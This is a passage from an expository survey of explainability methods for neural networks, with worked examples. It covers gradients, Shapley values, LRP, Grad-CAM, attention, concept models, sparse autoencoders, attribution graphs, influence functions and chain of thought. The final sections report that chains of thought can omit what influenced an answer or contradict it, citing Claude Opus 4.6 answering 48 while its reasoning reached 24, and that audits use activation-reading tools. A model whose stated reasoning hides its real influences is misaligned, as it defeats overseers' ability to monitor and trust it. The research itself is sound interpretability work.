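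The baseline affects the attributions as much as it did for Shapley values. Compared with an applicant at (1, 0), who scores 1, A has an extra point that is attributed entirely to x2. Compared with an applicant at (0, 1), who also scores 2, A has no difference in score to explain, so both attributions are 0. Any feature that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution, however the network uses it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition because it contains no objects. But a black ball on a white background would then get no attribution, a problem that Smilkov and colleagues point out for maps multiplied by pixel values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes alternatives, such as the average training image (a uniform grey for one large photograph collection) or an average over many baselines drawn from the data.

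The straight line is also a choice. Raising one feature to its final value before changing the other also satisfies completeness, and averaging the results of the two possible orders gives A's Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to features with identical roles and values. Averaging over several paths can also do this, as Shapley values do. For the function min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, while Shapley values give half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either method "somewhat subjective".

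They also report practical uses. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer required, the attributions showed that "charles" had become a spurious trigger for yes/no questions. In a chemistry network, several atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions because the architecture did not fully combine information from neighbouring atoms. A developer could check both findings in the data or the code, which makes them better evidence for the method than a heatmap that merely looks sensible.

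### Four results for one applicant

A now has four explanations of the same score, all of them exact:

| Method | x1 | x2 | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | How fast would A's score change if one feature changed by a tiny amount? |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 | How much would A lose if one feature fell to the baseline and the other stayed put? |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 1.5 | How much does each feature add on average, over every order in which the features could arrive? |
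| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 1.33 | How much does each feature add if both rise from the baseline together, in a straight line? |

The differences come from the bend in the function. Beyond the bend, the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other, and each method handles this dependence differently. For B, who lies on the same sloping part of the function as the baseline, occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give (0.5, 0.5), and so does the gradient after each entry is multiplied by its feature's value. Neither sampling error nor the baseline can explain the differences, because nothing was sampled and every method that uses a baseline uses (0, 0).

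These methods answer different questions, and the practical risk is mistaking one answer for another. Integrated Gradients gives A's savings 1.33 points, but saving more would not raise her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a positive attribution from Integrated Gradients or SHAP does not in general mean that increasing the feature would increase the output. The gradient of zero correctly shows that saving slightly more would not help A. To find out what would happen if she lost all her savings, she needs occlusion, which shows that she would lose 1 point and the loan.

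### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, propose a different method. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the units of the layer below, repeating this layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. The aim is conservation, meaning that each layer should hold the same total relevance as the one above. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) presents the method as a remedy for gradients that become numerically unstable in deep networks.

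You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, give the basic rule, known as the ε-rule:

`R_i = Σ_j [ z_ij / (Σ_k z_kj ± ε) ] × R_j`

Here z_ij is the input that unit j receives from unit i, which is i's activation times the connecting weight. A unit that supplied 30% of the input to j gets 30% of j's relevance. The small number ε, which takes the sign of the sum it is added to, prevents division by zero. In a purely linear network, the relevance scores equal those from occlusion with a baseline of zero.

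For B the rule gives (0.5, 0.5), like the other methods. For A it gives (0, 0). Her activation is 0 and sends nothing to the output, so her 2 points come entirely from the added constant and the relevance never reaches the inputs. But the lender could have built the same function differently, with two activations:

`f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + 2*x2) − max(0, x1 + 2*x2 − 2)`

This network gives every applicant without negative features the same score as the old network did. A's activations are now 3 and 1. The rule assigns them relevance of 3 and −1, and passes a third of each to x1 and two thirds to x2. Rewiring the network therefore changes her explanation to (0.67, 1.33), although her features and score stay the same.

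Sundararajan and colleagues made this objection to LRP in 2017. They require implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same attributions. Gradients have this property, and Integrated Gradients inherits it. The objection is hard to answer for someone in B's position, because the wiring doesn't affect any decision. It matters less to a developer who wants to know how a particular network works.

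#### Extending the rule to transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, need extra rules because they multiply activations by each other. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, its attention component compares a list of numbers called a query with a key from each available token. The softmax function turns the results into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The component then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of a third set of numbers, the values. The relevance assigned to that sum could be passed back to the weights, the values or both.

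You et al. compare two ways to distribute relevance through attention. CP-LRP, from 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP, from 2024, gives half to the values and half to the weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. With this halving, the scores depend on the order of multiplication. When a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying 2 by 3 first gives the three numbers relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 by 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. Occlusion gives each number 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero removes the whole product.

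On BERT, an older language model, You and colleagues found that CP-LRP agreed better with occlusion than AttnLRP did on two sets of film reviews. Leaving out the attention weights helped most in the middle and later layers. They suspect that AttnLRP's softmax rule causes the difference. Softmax produces equal weights even when the matches are all zero, and AttnLRP then spreads relevance over tokens that supplied no evidence. But AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete tokens in order of importance. Occlusion can be wrong itself, as when it gave an applicant at (2, 1) zero for both features, so agreement with it can't establish which version is more faithful.

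Programs called LRP may not all do the same thing. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early transformer implementations applied the rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the feed-forward blocks, the other main component. *Revisiting LRP* adds relevance for a token's position in the text. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies rules to each elementary operation that the software records, so new architectures don't need their own versions. The calculation can take little compute. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) runs it as a single backward pass with modified gradients, multiplied by the input. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules while a model is answering, to reduce statements that its input doesn't support.

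### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), produces heatmaps from a convolutional network's inner layers. Each such layer slides many small filters over the image. Every filter yields a feature map, a coarse grid of activations that records how strongly the filter responded in each place. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to parts of objects but the grid still preserves their location. The procedure has four steps:

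1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps `A^k` and the score `y` for the class in question.
2. Compute the gradient of y with respect to every cell of every feature map, and average it over the cells of each map. The average is that map's weight, `α_k`.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results, and replace negative cells with zero: `L = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)`.
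4. Stretch the resulting grid to the size of the image and lay it over the picture as colours.

Suppose a picture has a cat at the top left and a dog at the bottom right, and the layer has only two feature maps. The first has a 4 at the top left. The second has a 3 at the bottom right and a 1 at the top left. If the weights for "cat" are 0.5 and −0.5, the top left comes to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The bottom right comes to −1.5, which is set to 0 because it is negative, so the heatmap highlights only the cat. If the weights are reversed for "dog", it highlights only the dog.

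This dependence on the class is Grad-CAM's main advantage. Selvaraju and colleagues found that some sharper methods, such as guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog". Grad-CAM's maps resembled those from occlusion but took a small fraction of the computation. The maps are coarse, because the grid in the networks they used was only 14 by 14, so Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied the heatmap by the guided-backpropagation picture to recover details such as a cat's stripes.

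Grad-CAM works on an existing network without changing it. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), required a special architecture and retraining, which raised the classification error by about 3 percentage points. When Selvaraju and colleagues used heatmaps to draw boxes around objects, the error was 56.5% for Grad-CAM, 57.2% for CAM and 61.1% for plain gradients. These figures measure how well the heatmaps locate objects, not how well they show what the classifier relied on. If a classifier recognises a butterfly by the leaf it sits on, the heatmap should highlight the leaf, but this test would count that as an error.

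In *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied Grad-CAM to factory inspection, where the dangerous error is a missed defect. They compared its heatmaps with those of FullGrad, a method that combines gradients from all layers and produces much the same map for any class. When the network classified a part as sound but FullGrad's map overlapped more with the "defect" heatmap than with the "sound" one, they flagged the part. On a test set with 110 defective parts, the network missed 19. The comparison caught 10 of these and wrongly flagged 64 sound parts, while a threshold on the network's confidence caught 2. Also altering each image towards "defect" caught 17, but false alarms rose to 468 out of 887. The heatmaps evidently contained information that the confidence score lacked, though a factory would have to decide whether it could afford the re-inspections.

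### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights seem to offer an explanation that the network has already computed, since they measure how much each token contributes to the attention layer's weighted sum. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the words with high weights were responsible for the output. They mainly used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward, with an attention layer on top.

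"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. It used a rank correlation, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is none. In a recurrent network classifying film reviews, attention scored about 0.37 against gradients and 0.30 against leaving words out. For sorting newsgroup messages, both figures were around 0.1. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients on the reviews was about 0.65. Agreement was likely lower in the recurrent network because it mixes information from surrounding words before the attention layer weighs them, so a high weight on a word such as "waste" is partly a weight on its neighbours.

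Jain and Wallace then replaced the attention weights. In one negative review, the network attended mostly to "waste". They found other weights that favoured "was" and left the prediction at 0.01, and shuffling the original weights changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. They reasoned that if either set of weights would have led to the same output, it is misleading to call "waste" the cause.

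Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computed them and searched for a new set for each text separately, so no trained model had produced the new weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

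Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested models that gave every word equal weight. On two news datasets this barely lowered performance, so attention contributed little there and those datasets could not be used to judge whether it explains a model's decisions. They also trained eight copies of each model to measure how much attention varies from random starts alone. It varied a good deal on diabetes records, which made the alternative weights for those records less surprising.

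Next they trained complete models to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. They found such models, but the attention weights could not be made to differ from the originals as much as Jain and Wallace's had. To compare the alternative weights with the originals, Wiegreffe and Pinter used each set in a simple network that processed every word separately. On the film reviews, the network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternatives. The original weights therefore held information about which words matter for the task. This does not show that they drove the first model's decisions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention.

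*Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) still describes the question as contested. Much of the research has moved from viewing attention to changing it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces this shift partly to these results and to a 2019 study by Serrano and Smith, in which removing words with high attention often had little effect. Other work combines attention with gradients, which generally works better than attention alone, according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

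The newer experiments mostly support the sceptics. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) made small language models attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which earlier tests had suggested help a model keep track of context. Attention to them rose by 16 to 24%, but two models performed no differently, a third showed early signs of doing worse, and the gains and losses in a fourth roughly cancelled out. The largest model had only 3.2 billion parameters, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only over short distances, so the result may not apply to current systems.

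*When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (2026) found a subtler failure in a network that forecasts electricity demand. The attention pattern was not noise, since it was stable and became nearly flat when the researchers removed the variation in the weather forecast. But the hour with the most attention was a poor guide to the hour of predicted peak demand, although a viewer would naturally assume the two matched.

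A system for recognising pain in sheep's faces, described in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026), produced tidy attention maps and fluent accompanying text. Removing the attention component that linked the images to the text lowered the system's score by only 0.010, from 0.578 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct labels. The component may still have been relevant, because the dataset was small and other parts of the network may have held the same information. But the maps alone did not show that the system could do almost as well without this component. The paper recommends running this removal test routinely wherever developers offer attention as an explanation.

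## Explanations from concepts, internal features and training examples

A heatmap can show that a classifier relied on a zebra's flank, but not whether it responded to the stripes, the colour or the shape. To find out, an examiner has to look at what the network represents in its inner layers. Tracing where the network learned this also requires the training examples.

### Testing for a concept with TCAV

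Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a way to ask a network about a concept such as stripes. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), works as follows:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures. They need not come from the network's training data.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
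3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector v.
4. For each zebra photograph x, calculate how fast the "zebra" score rises as the activations move in that direction: `S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v`. Here a(x) stands for the layer's activations and h for the rest of the network.

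The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. It describes the whole class, so it is a global explanation. It depends only on the sign of S, so a weak sensitivity to stripes counts as much as a strong one.

Any two sets of pictures yield a direction, even two random ones, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They discard a concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. For zebras, this test removed a misleadingly high score for "dotted" in one layer.

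In two widely used image classifiers, TCAV linked red to fire engines and stripes to zebras. It also linked the concept "female" to aprons, although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender. In a model that graded diabetic eye disease, TCAV gave a high score for the mild grade to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The model often mistook mild cases for moderate ones, so the finding pointed to a real error.

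Kim and colleagues also trained networks on captioned photographs, some with the wrong caption, and then measured each network's accuracy with the captions removed. This test showed whether a network had used the picture or the caption, and the TCAV scores closely matched its results.

The version of the lender's network with two activations shows how TCAV can mislead. The network's score is the first activation minus the second. Applicant A's activations are (3, 1) and B's are (1, 0). If A is the example of the concept "well off" and B is the counterexample, the direction from B to A is (2, 1). Moving in this direction raises the score for every applicant, including A, but it leads to activations that no applicant can have. A small rise in A's income or savings would increase both activations equally and leave her score unchanged.

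The choice of examples also matters. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first. TCAV needs white-box access to activations and gradients, and it covers only the concepts that users think to test. Its scores don't add up to the output, so they don't measure how much remains unexplained.

### Concept bottleneck models

A network may not represent a concept clearly enough for anyone to find it after training. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tried to read bird attributes, such as wing colour, from an ordinary classifier's activations and got 9.3% of them wrong. A network trained to predict the attributes got about 3% wrong.

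A concept bottleneck model computes `ŷ = f(g(x))`, where g predicts named concepts from the input and f predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For knee X-rays, g estimated ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and f used them to grade arthritis. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that value and get a new grade. The change in grade shows how the model would respond to a different finding, but not what would happen to the patient's knee.

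Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. The independent version trains f on the true concept labels, while the sequential version trains it on g's predictions. The joint version trains both parts together, so training can adjust g's concept predictions to reduce f's error. On the X-rays, the joint model had a slightly smaller error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441). On photographs of 200 bird species, the ordinary network got 17.5% wrong, the joint model 19.9% and the independent model 24.0%.

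### Concepts that leak

The joint model can adjust its concepts in ways that undermine the explanation. Suppose it gives "black wings" a probability of 0.91 for every crow and 0.97 for every raven. Both values correctly indicate black wings, but f can use the difference between them to distinguish the species. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that a concept's value carries information that the concept itself does not.

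Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards the network for encoding a concept in the corresponding activation but does not penalise it for encoding anything else there. In the worst case, one activation could encode the entire image.

An earlier fix, the hard bottleneck, passes only a yes or no to f. Almudévar and colleagues instead add a penalty that pulls the activation towards a fixed value for each label, such as 3 for yes and −3 for no. Crows and ravens would then have nearly the same value for "black wings", so that value could carry little hidden information.

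*Concept Flow Models* (2026) replaces the single bottleneck with a hierarchy of small ones, each of which handles part of the classification. The paper proves that a single bottleneck can keep the classes separable even when its concepts are random directions, provided there are enough of them. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts in a single bottleneck mean what their names suggest. A hierarchy with m decision points needs about m times as many random concepts to keep the classes separable.

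Leakage tests can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052, a probabilistic version 0.108 and an energy-based version 0.002. But the energy-based version predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its low score is weak evidence that the concepts explain the answer.

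*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains each model with the concept labels shuffled among the images. The labels then carry no information about the image or the answer, so a model that still predicts well must be getting its information some other way (leakage). The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage in these tests, but a "label-free" bottleneck, a kind designed to avoid labelling concepts by hand, leaked strongly.

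*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are rarely complete. With only 22 bird concepts, a non-leaking model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a hybrid model with 500 extra unnamed activations identified 73.3%.

Espinosa Zarlenga trained the hybrid to predict well after a user had replaced all its concept values with the true ones, which made the corrections effective. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the hybrid's five activations with the largest weights were also in the non-leaking model's top five, about the same overlap as between two non-leaking models. Without this extra training objective, the average was 2.0.

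The hybrid therefore seems to use its named concepts much as the non-leaking model does. But much of its extra accuracy comes from information outside those concepts, which the explanation leaves out. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a non-leaking model can explain no more than the hybrid and is much less accurate. That is a good reason to use the hybrid, but its concepts are not necessarily the whole reason for an answer.

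Correcting every concept is also unrealistic when there are dozens. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training objective, the fully corrected models did slightly better than the uncorrected ones. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model at some point did worse than with no corrections.

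This can happen because f has learned to combine the named concepts, including their usual errors, with the unnamed activations. Correcting one concept then creates a combination f has not seen. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for any single correction that increases the error. With this penalty, the share of harmful orders fell to 51.4% and the average worst harm, already small, fell by 93%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. An expert who corrects a real mistake can still make the answer worse, though usually not by much.

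An outside examiner can't add a concept bottleneck to a finished network without retraining it. Even without leakage, the bottleneck explains only the step from concepts to answer. An ordinary deep network still performs the step from image to concepts, and it may predict "black wings" from the background.

### Prototype networks

Prototype networks explain a decision by showing that part of the input, such as part of a bird, looks like part of a training image. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. The network compares the activations in each cell of a convolutional layer's grid with several stored prototypes for each class and keeps the best match for each prototype. A final linear layer combines these matches into class scores. To make the prototypes visible, the training procedure replaces each one with the activations of the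 most similar patch from a training image of the same class.

The comparison uses activations, so two patches may match even if they don't look alike to a person. A match also doesn't show whether the colour or the shape caused it.

Another common failure is prototype collapse, in which all the prototypes for a class settle on the same part, such as a bird's beak. Jia and colleagues attribute this to ordinary training, which separates the classes by pulling the activations for each one towards a single point. Earlier designs penalised similar prototypes, but the classification objective could outweigh the penalty. Jia and colleagues require the prototypes for each class to be perpendicular to each other, which makes a complete collapse impossible.

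Perpendicular prototypes still don't guarantee a unique explanation. If all the prototypes for a class have equal weight, rotating them together leaves the class score unchanged, so different sets of "parts" can fit the same decisions. Jia and colleagues add penalties that favour small regions with little overlap. The explanations become easier to read, but this is partly because the designers chose what a part should look like.

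Like a concept bottleneck, a prototype network needs control over training and leaves the layers that compute its activations unexplained.

### Sparse autoencoders

TCAV and concept bottlenecks both require people to name the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder can be used to look for concepts in the activations of a trained network without naming them first. In language models, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has units and spreads each concept over many units.

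The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations a as a combination of features. A feature here is a direction in the activations, not an input such as income. The autoencoder computes feature values z, rebuilds the activations from them as â, and minimises a loss:

`z = max(0, W·a + b)`

`â = D·z + c`

`loss = |a − â|² + λ × Σ z_i`

Each column of D is a unit vector in the direction of one feature. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second, weighted by λ, encourages the autoencoder to use only a few of its features at a time, out of what may be millions.

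Suppose a layer has activations (3, 4), and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. The second version has the lower loss, and it is easier to read because it uses a single feature. But with λ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when that feature's value is 4.95 rather than 5, so the penalty also leaves part of the activations unexplained.

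People then have to work out what the features mean. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) label a feature by examining the passages where it is active, the tokens it makes more likely and its connections to other features. They sometimes start from computer-generated labels but generally find human labels more reliable. Other researchers train models to translate activations into whole sentences.

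A feature's label can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues thought, based on sample texts, that one feature meant a sum ended in 5. When they tested it on every two-digit addition, it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Few subjects other than arithmetic allow such a complete check. Features can also be too narrow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature active on all of them.

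A list of active features shows what a layer represents but not how the model used that information. Researchers therefore compare the features with random baselines and alter the features to see how the output changes.

### An attribution graph from prompt to answer

An attribution graph links features to explain one output. Ameisen and colleagues build it with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder predicts the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks, in the same layer and all later ones, rather than reconstructing the activations it reads. Like the autoencoder's loss, its loss combines a reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, but the penalty levels off for strongly active features. The transcoder can replace the feed-forward blocks, which gives a replacement model made of features that people can try to label.

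The replacement is imperfect. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. The graph therefore includes error nodes, which add back what the features failed to reconstruct on that prompt. The graph also keeps the attention weights fixed at their values in the original model.

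With these adjustments, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The link from a source s to a target t has strength `A = a_s × w`, where a_s is the source's activation and w is the total weight of the direct paths between them. A short prompt can produce millions of links. Software removes the least influential nodes, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. The researchers then group related features by hand.

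Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence that called for the capital of the state where Dallas lies, and used this method to trace its answer, "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer or worked out the state first. In the graph, the main steps were:

1. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas".
2. Features for "capital" activated a group that promoted naming a capital, which the researchers labelled "say a capital".
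3. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together activated "say Austin", which raised the probability of "Austin".

The graph also contained evidence of a shortcut alongside these steps. Because the graph described the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues had to test whether the original model worked the same way. After they had settled on labels and groups for the features, they inhibited one group at a time in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values.

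Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals. The researchers then took the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland and activated them in place of "Texas", and the model answered "Sacramento". This result is strong evidence that the answer depended on an internal representation of the state, because someone who knew only the graph could have predicted it.

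The agreement between the graph and the other measurements is weaker evidence. In these experiments, Ameisen and colleagues held the altered activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects were guaranteed to match the graph. They typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. In a broader comparison, the replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

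Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published case studies are drawn from those successes. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph did not show why the model refused. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model chose B because B was marked internally as correct. It did not show how the model identified B as correct, because that information had travelled through attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the graphs to explain attention weights in terms of features.

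Attribution graphs need white-box access and a trained transcoder, and training one can take a lot of computation. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced *circuit-tracer*, a library that builds graphs for popular models with public weights. It works with models that already have trained transcoders, and users can test a graph by changing features. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. But nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku without access to its weights.

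### Influence functions

The graph traces "Austin" to features for Texas, but not to the texts from which the model learned the capital of Texas. One could measure a training example's effect directly by removing it, retraining the model and comparing the outputs, but doing this for every example would take far too much computation. Influence functions, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining.

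Suppose training on n examples has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss. Removing example z would change an output F(x) by approximately:

`ΔF(x) ≈ (1/n) × ∇F(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)`

All gradients here are with respect to the parameters, not the inputs. ∇L(z) measures how the loss on z changes with each parameter, and ∇F(x) measures how the output for x changes with each parameter. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Its inverse converts the effect of removing z's gradient from training into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss is flatter.

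A one-parameter model shows how accurate the approximation is. Suppose a lender sets every new customer's credit limit to the average of four past limits of 2, 4, 6 and 12 thousand pounds, so the model's output is 6. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and the pull of the largest example is 6 − 12 = −6. The formula predicts that removing this example would change the output by −6/4 = −1.5. The true change is −2, since the other three limits average 4. With 1,000 past limits, the formula's estimate would be only 0.1% too small, because removing one example would barely move the parameter.

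For a large network, H is too large to write down, since a model with a billion parameters would need a matrix with a billion billion entries. In 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They treated each layer separately, approximated its part of H with much smaller matrices, and left out the attention parameters. They also needed a gradient for every training passage they considered, so they shortlisted passages by searching for overlapping words.

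Large networks rarely finish training at an exact minimum, and H may have no stable inverse, so researchers add a constant to its diagonal, a step called damping. The result is best read as an estimate of how the existing model would change if the example counted slightly less, not of what training from scratch without it would produce. Each source of a fact can also have little influence when many others repeat it. If a thousand documents give the capital of Texas, removing any one would change little, even though the model learned the answer from them together.

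Influence functions need the training data as well as the weights and gradients, so few outsiders can use them. They identify influential training documents but not the steps between the prompt and the answer, which attribution graphs are meant to trace.

### Tracing text to matching text

A simpler approach is to search the training data for text that matches the model's answer. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its open OLMo models, finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training text and shows the documents that contain them. It uses an index built in advance, so it can search trillions of tokens in seconds. It needs the training text and the answer, but not the model's weights or gradients.

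An exact match is easy for anyone to check, unlike an influence score. It can reveal that a model has copied a passage or repeated a false statement from a particular site. But it doesn't show that the matching document caused the answer, since the model might have produced the same common phrase without it. The search also misses sources that the model paraphrased. If an answer about Austin has no match, a document that states the same fact in different words may still have been the model's only source for it.

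## Explanations written in words

Suppose the lender refuses applicant B and tells her, "Your savings are too low." At least three kinds of software could have written that sentence. A text generator could have learned to write such sentences from reasons that loan officers gave in the past. A language model that decides on loans could have written it in its chain of thought before refusing the loan. Or a separate model could have read the activations behind the decision and put them into words. B would see the same sentence in each case, so she couldn't tell how closely it was connected to her refusal.

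### Generators trained on human reasons

In 2016, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues trained a network to write captions that justified the output of a bird classifier. The network received features of the photograph and the species the classifier had chosen, and wrote a sentence about, for example, the colour of the bill. The researchers trained it on people's descriptions of bird photographs and gave it an extra reward when another program could identify the species from the caption alone. Training therefore favoured captions that mentioned visible features typical of the species, whether or not the classifier had used them. If the classifier recognised a seabird by the water behind it, the caption could still be about the bill. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged this and called their captions justifications, as opposed to introspective explanations of how the classifier worked.

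In 2018, Jinkyu Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues tried to tie written explanations of driving more closely to the driving network's computation. Their model wrote reasons for a car's actions, such as slowing down because of a red light. They trained it to attend to the same parts of the camera image as the network that predicted speed and steering, though this link is subject to the usual doubts about attention weights. The example reasons it learned from also came from people who had watched recordings and inferred why a human driver had acted.

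Chatbots also learn to give reasons from human text, and Claude's schoolbook account of adding 36 and 59 had the same fault as the captions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on measured outcomes instead. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave a wrong description of what a short function returns in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. The researchers used many such experiments to train models to predict, yes or no, whether a given edit would change the models' own behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on kinds of prompt left out of the training. Training them to write full explanations gave mixed results. An experiment can show whether one edit matters, but it doesn't supply a complete and correct explanation for the model to learn from.

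### Chain of thought

A language model writes one token at a time and adds each token to its input before computing the next, so later tokens can draw on steps the model has already written out. Unlike a bird caption, a chain of thought comes before the answer and can help to cause it.

But the answer depends on the prompt as well as on the chain:

`chain = g(prompt)`

`answer = f(prompt, chain)`

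Suppose a language model assesses B's application, and the prompt includes a remark that the branch manager expects a refusal. The remark could affect the answer through f, because attention can carry information from the prompt to the answer whatever the chain contains. It could also affect the answer through g, by leading the model to list B's weak points and skip her strong ones. The list would be a cause of the refusal, and deleting it might reverse the decision. But if the chain never mentions the remark, someone reading the chain can't tell what shaped the list.

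Training does little to prevent such omissions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training evaluates a chain of thought by its answer, and a model can get the answer right without accurately describing how it did so. Training also partly determines whether a model mentions an influence. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, cites a proof that, under idealised conditions, training can make a model state a belief more often without changing the belief. A chain that doesn't mention an influence is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Researchers have planted hints in prompts to measure how often models omit an influence.

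A model's chain of thought and its answer can also openly disagree. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a problem to which Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly answered 48, although its written calculations kept arriving at 24. They had suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers.

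### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models that learn to put a target model's activations into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related one. NLAs could reveal what a chain of thought leaves out, and Anthropic has used them for this purpose in audits, including the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The target model never receives the NLA's text as input, so, as Denamganaï notes, the text can't influence what the model does.

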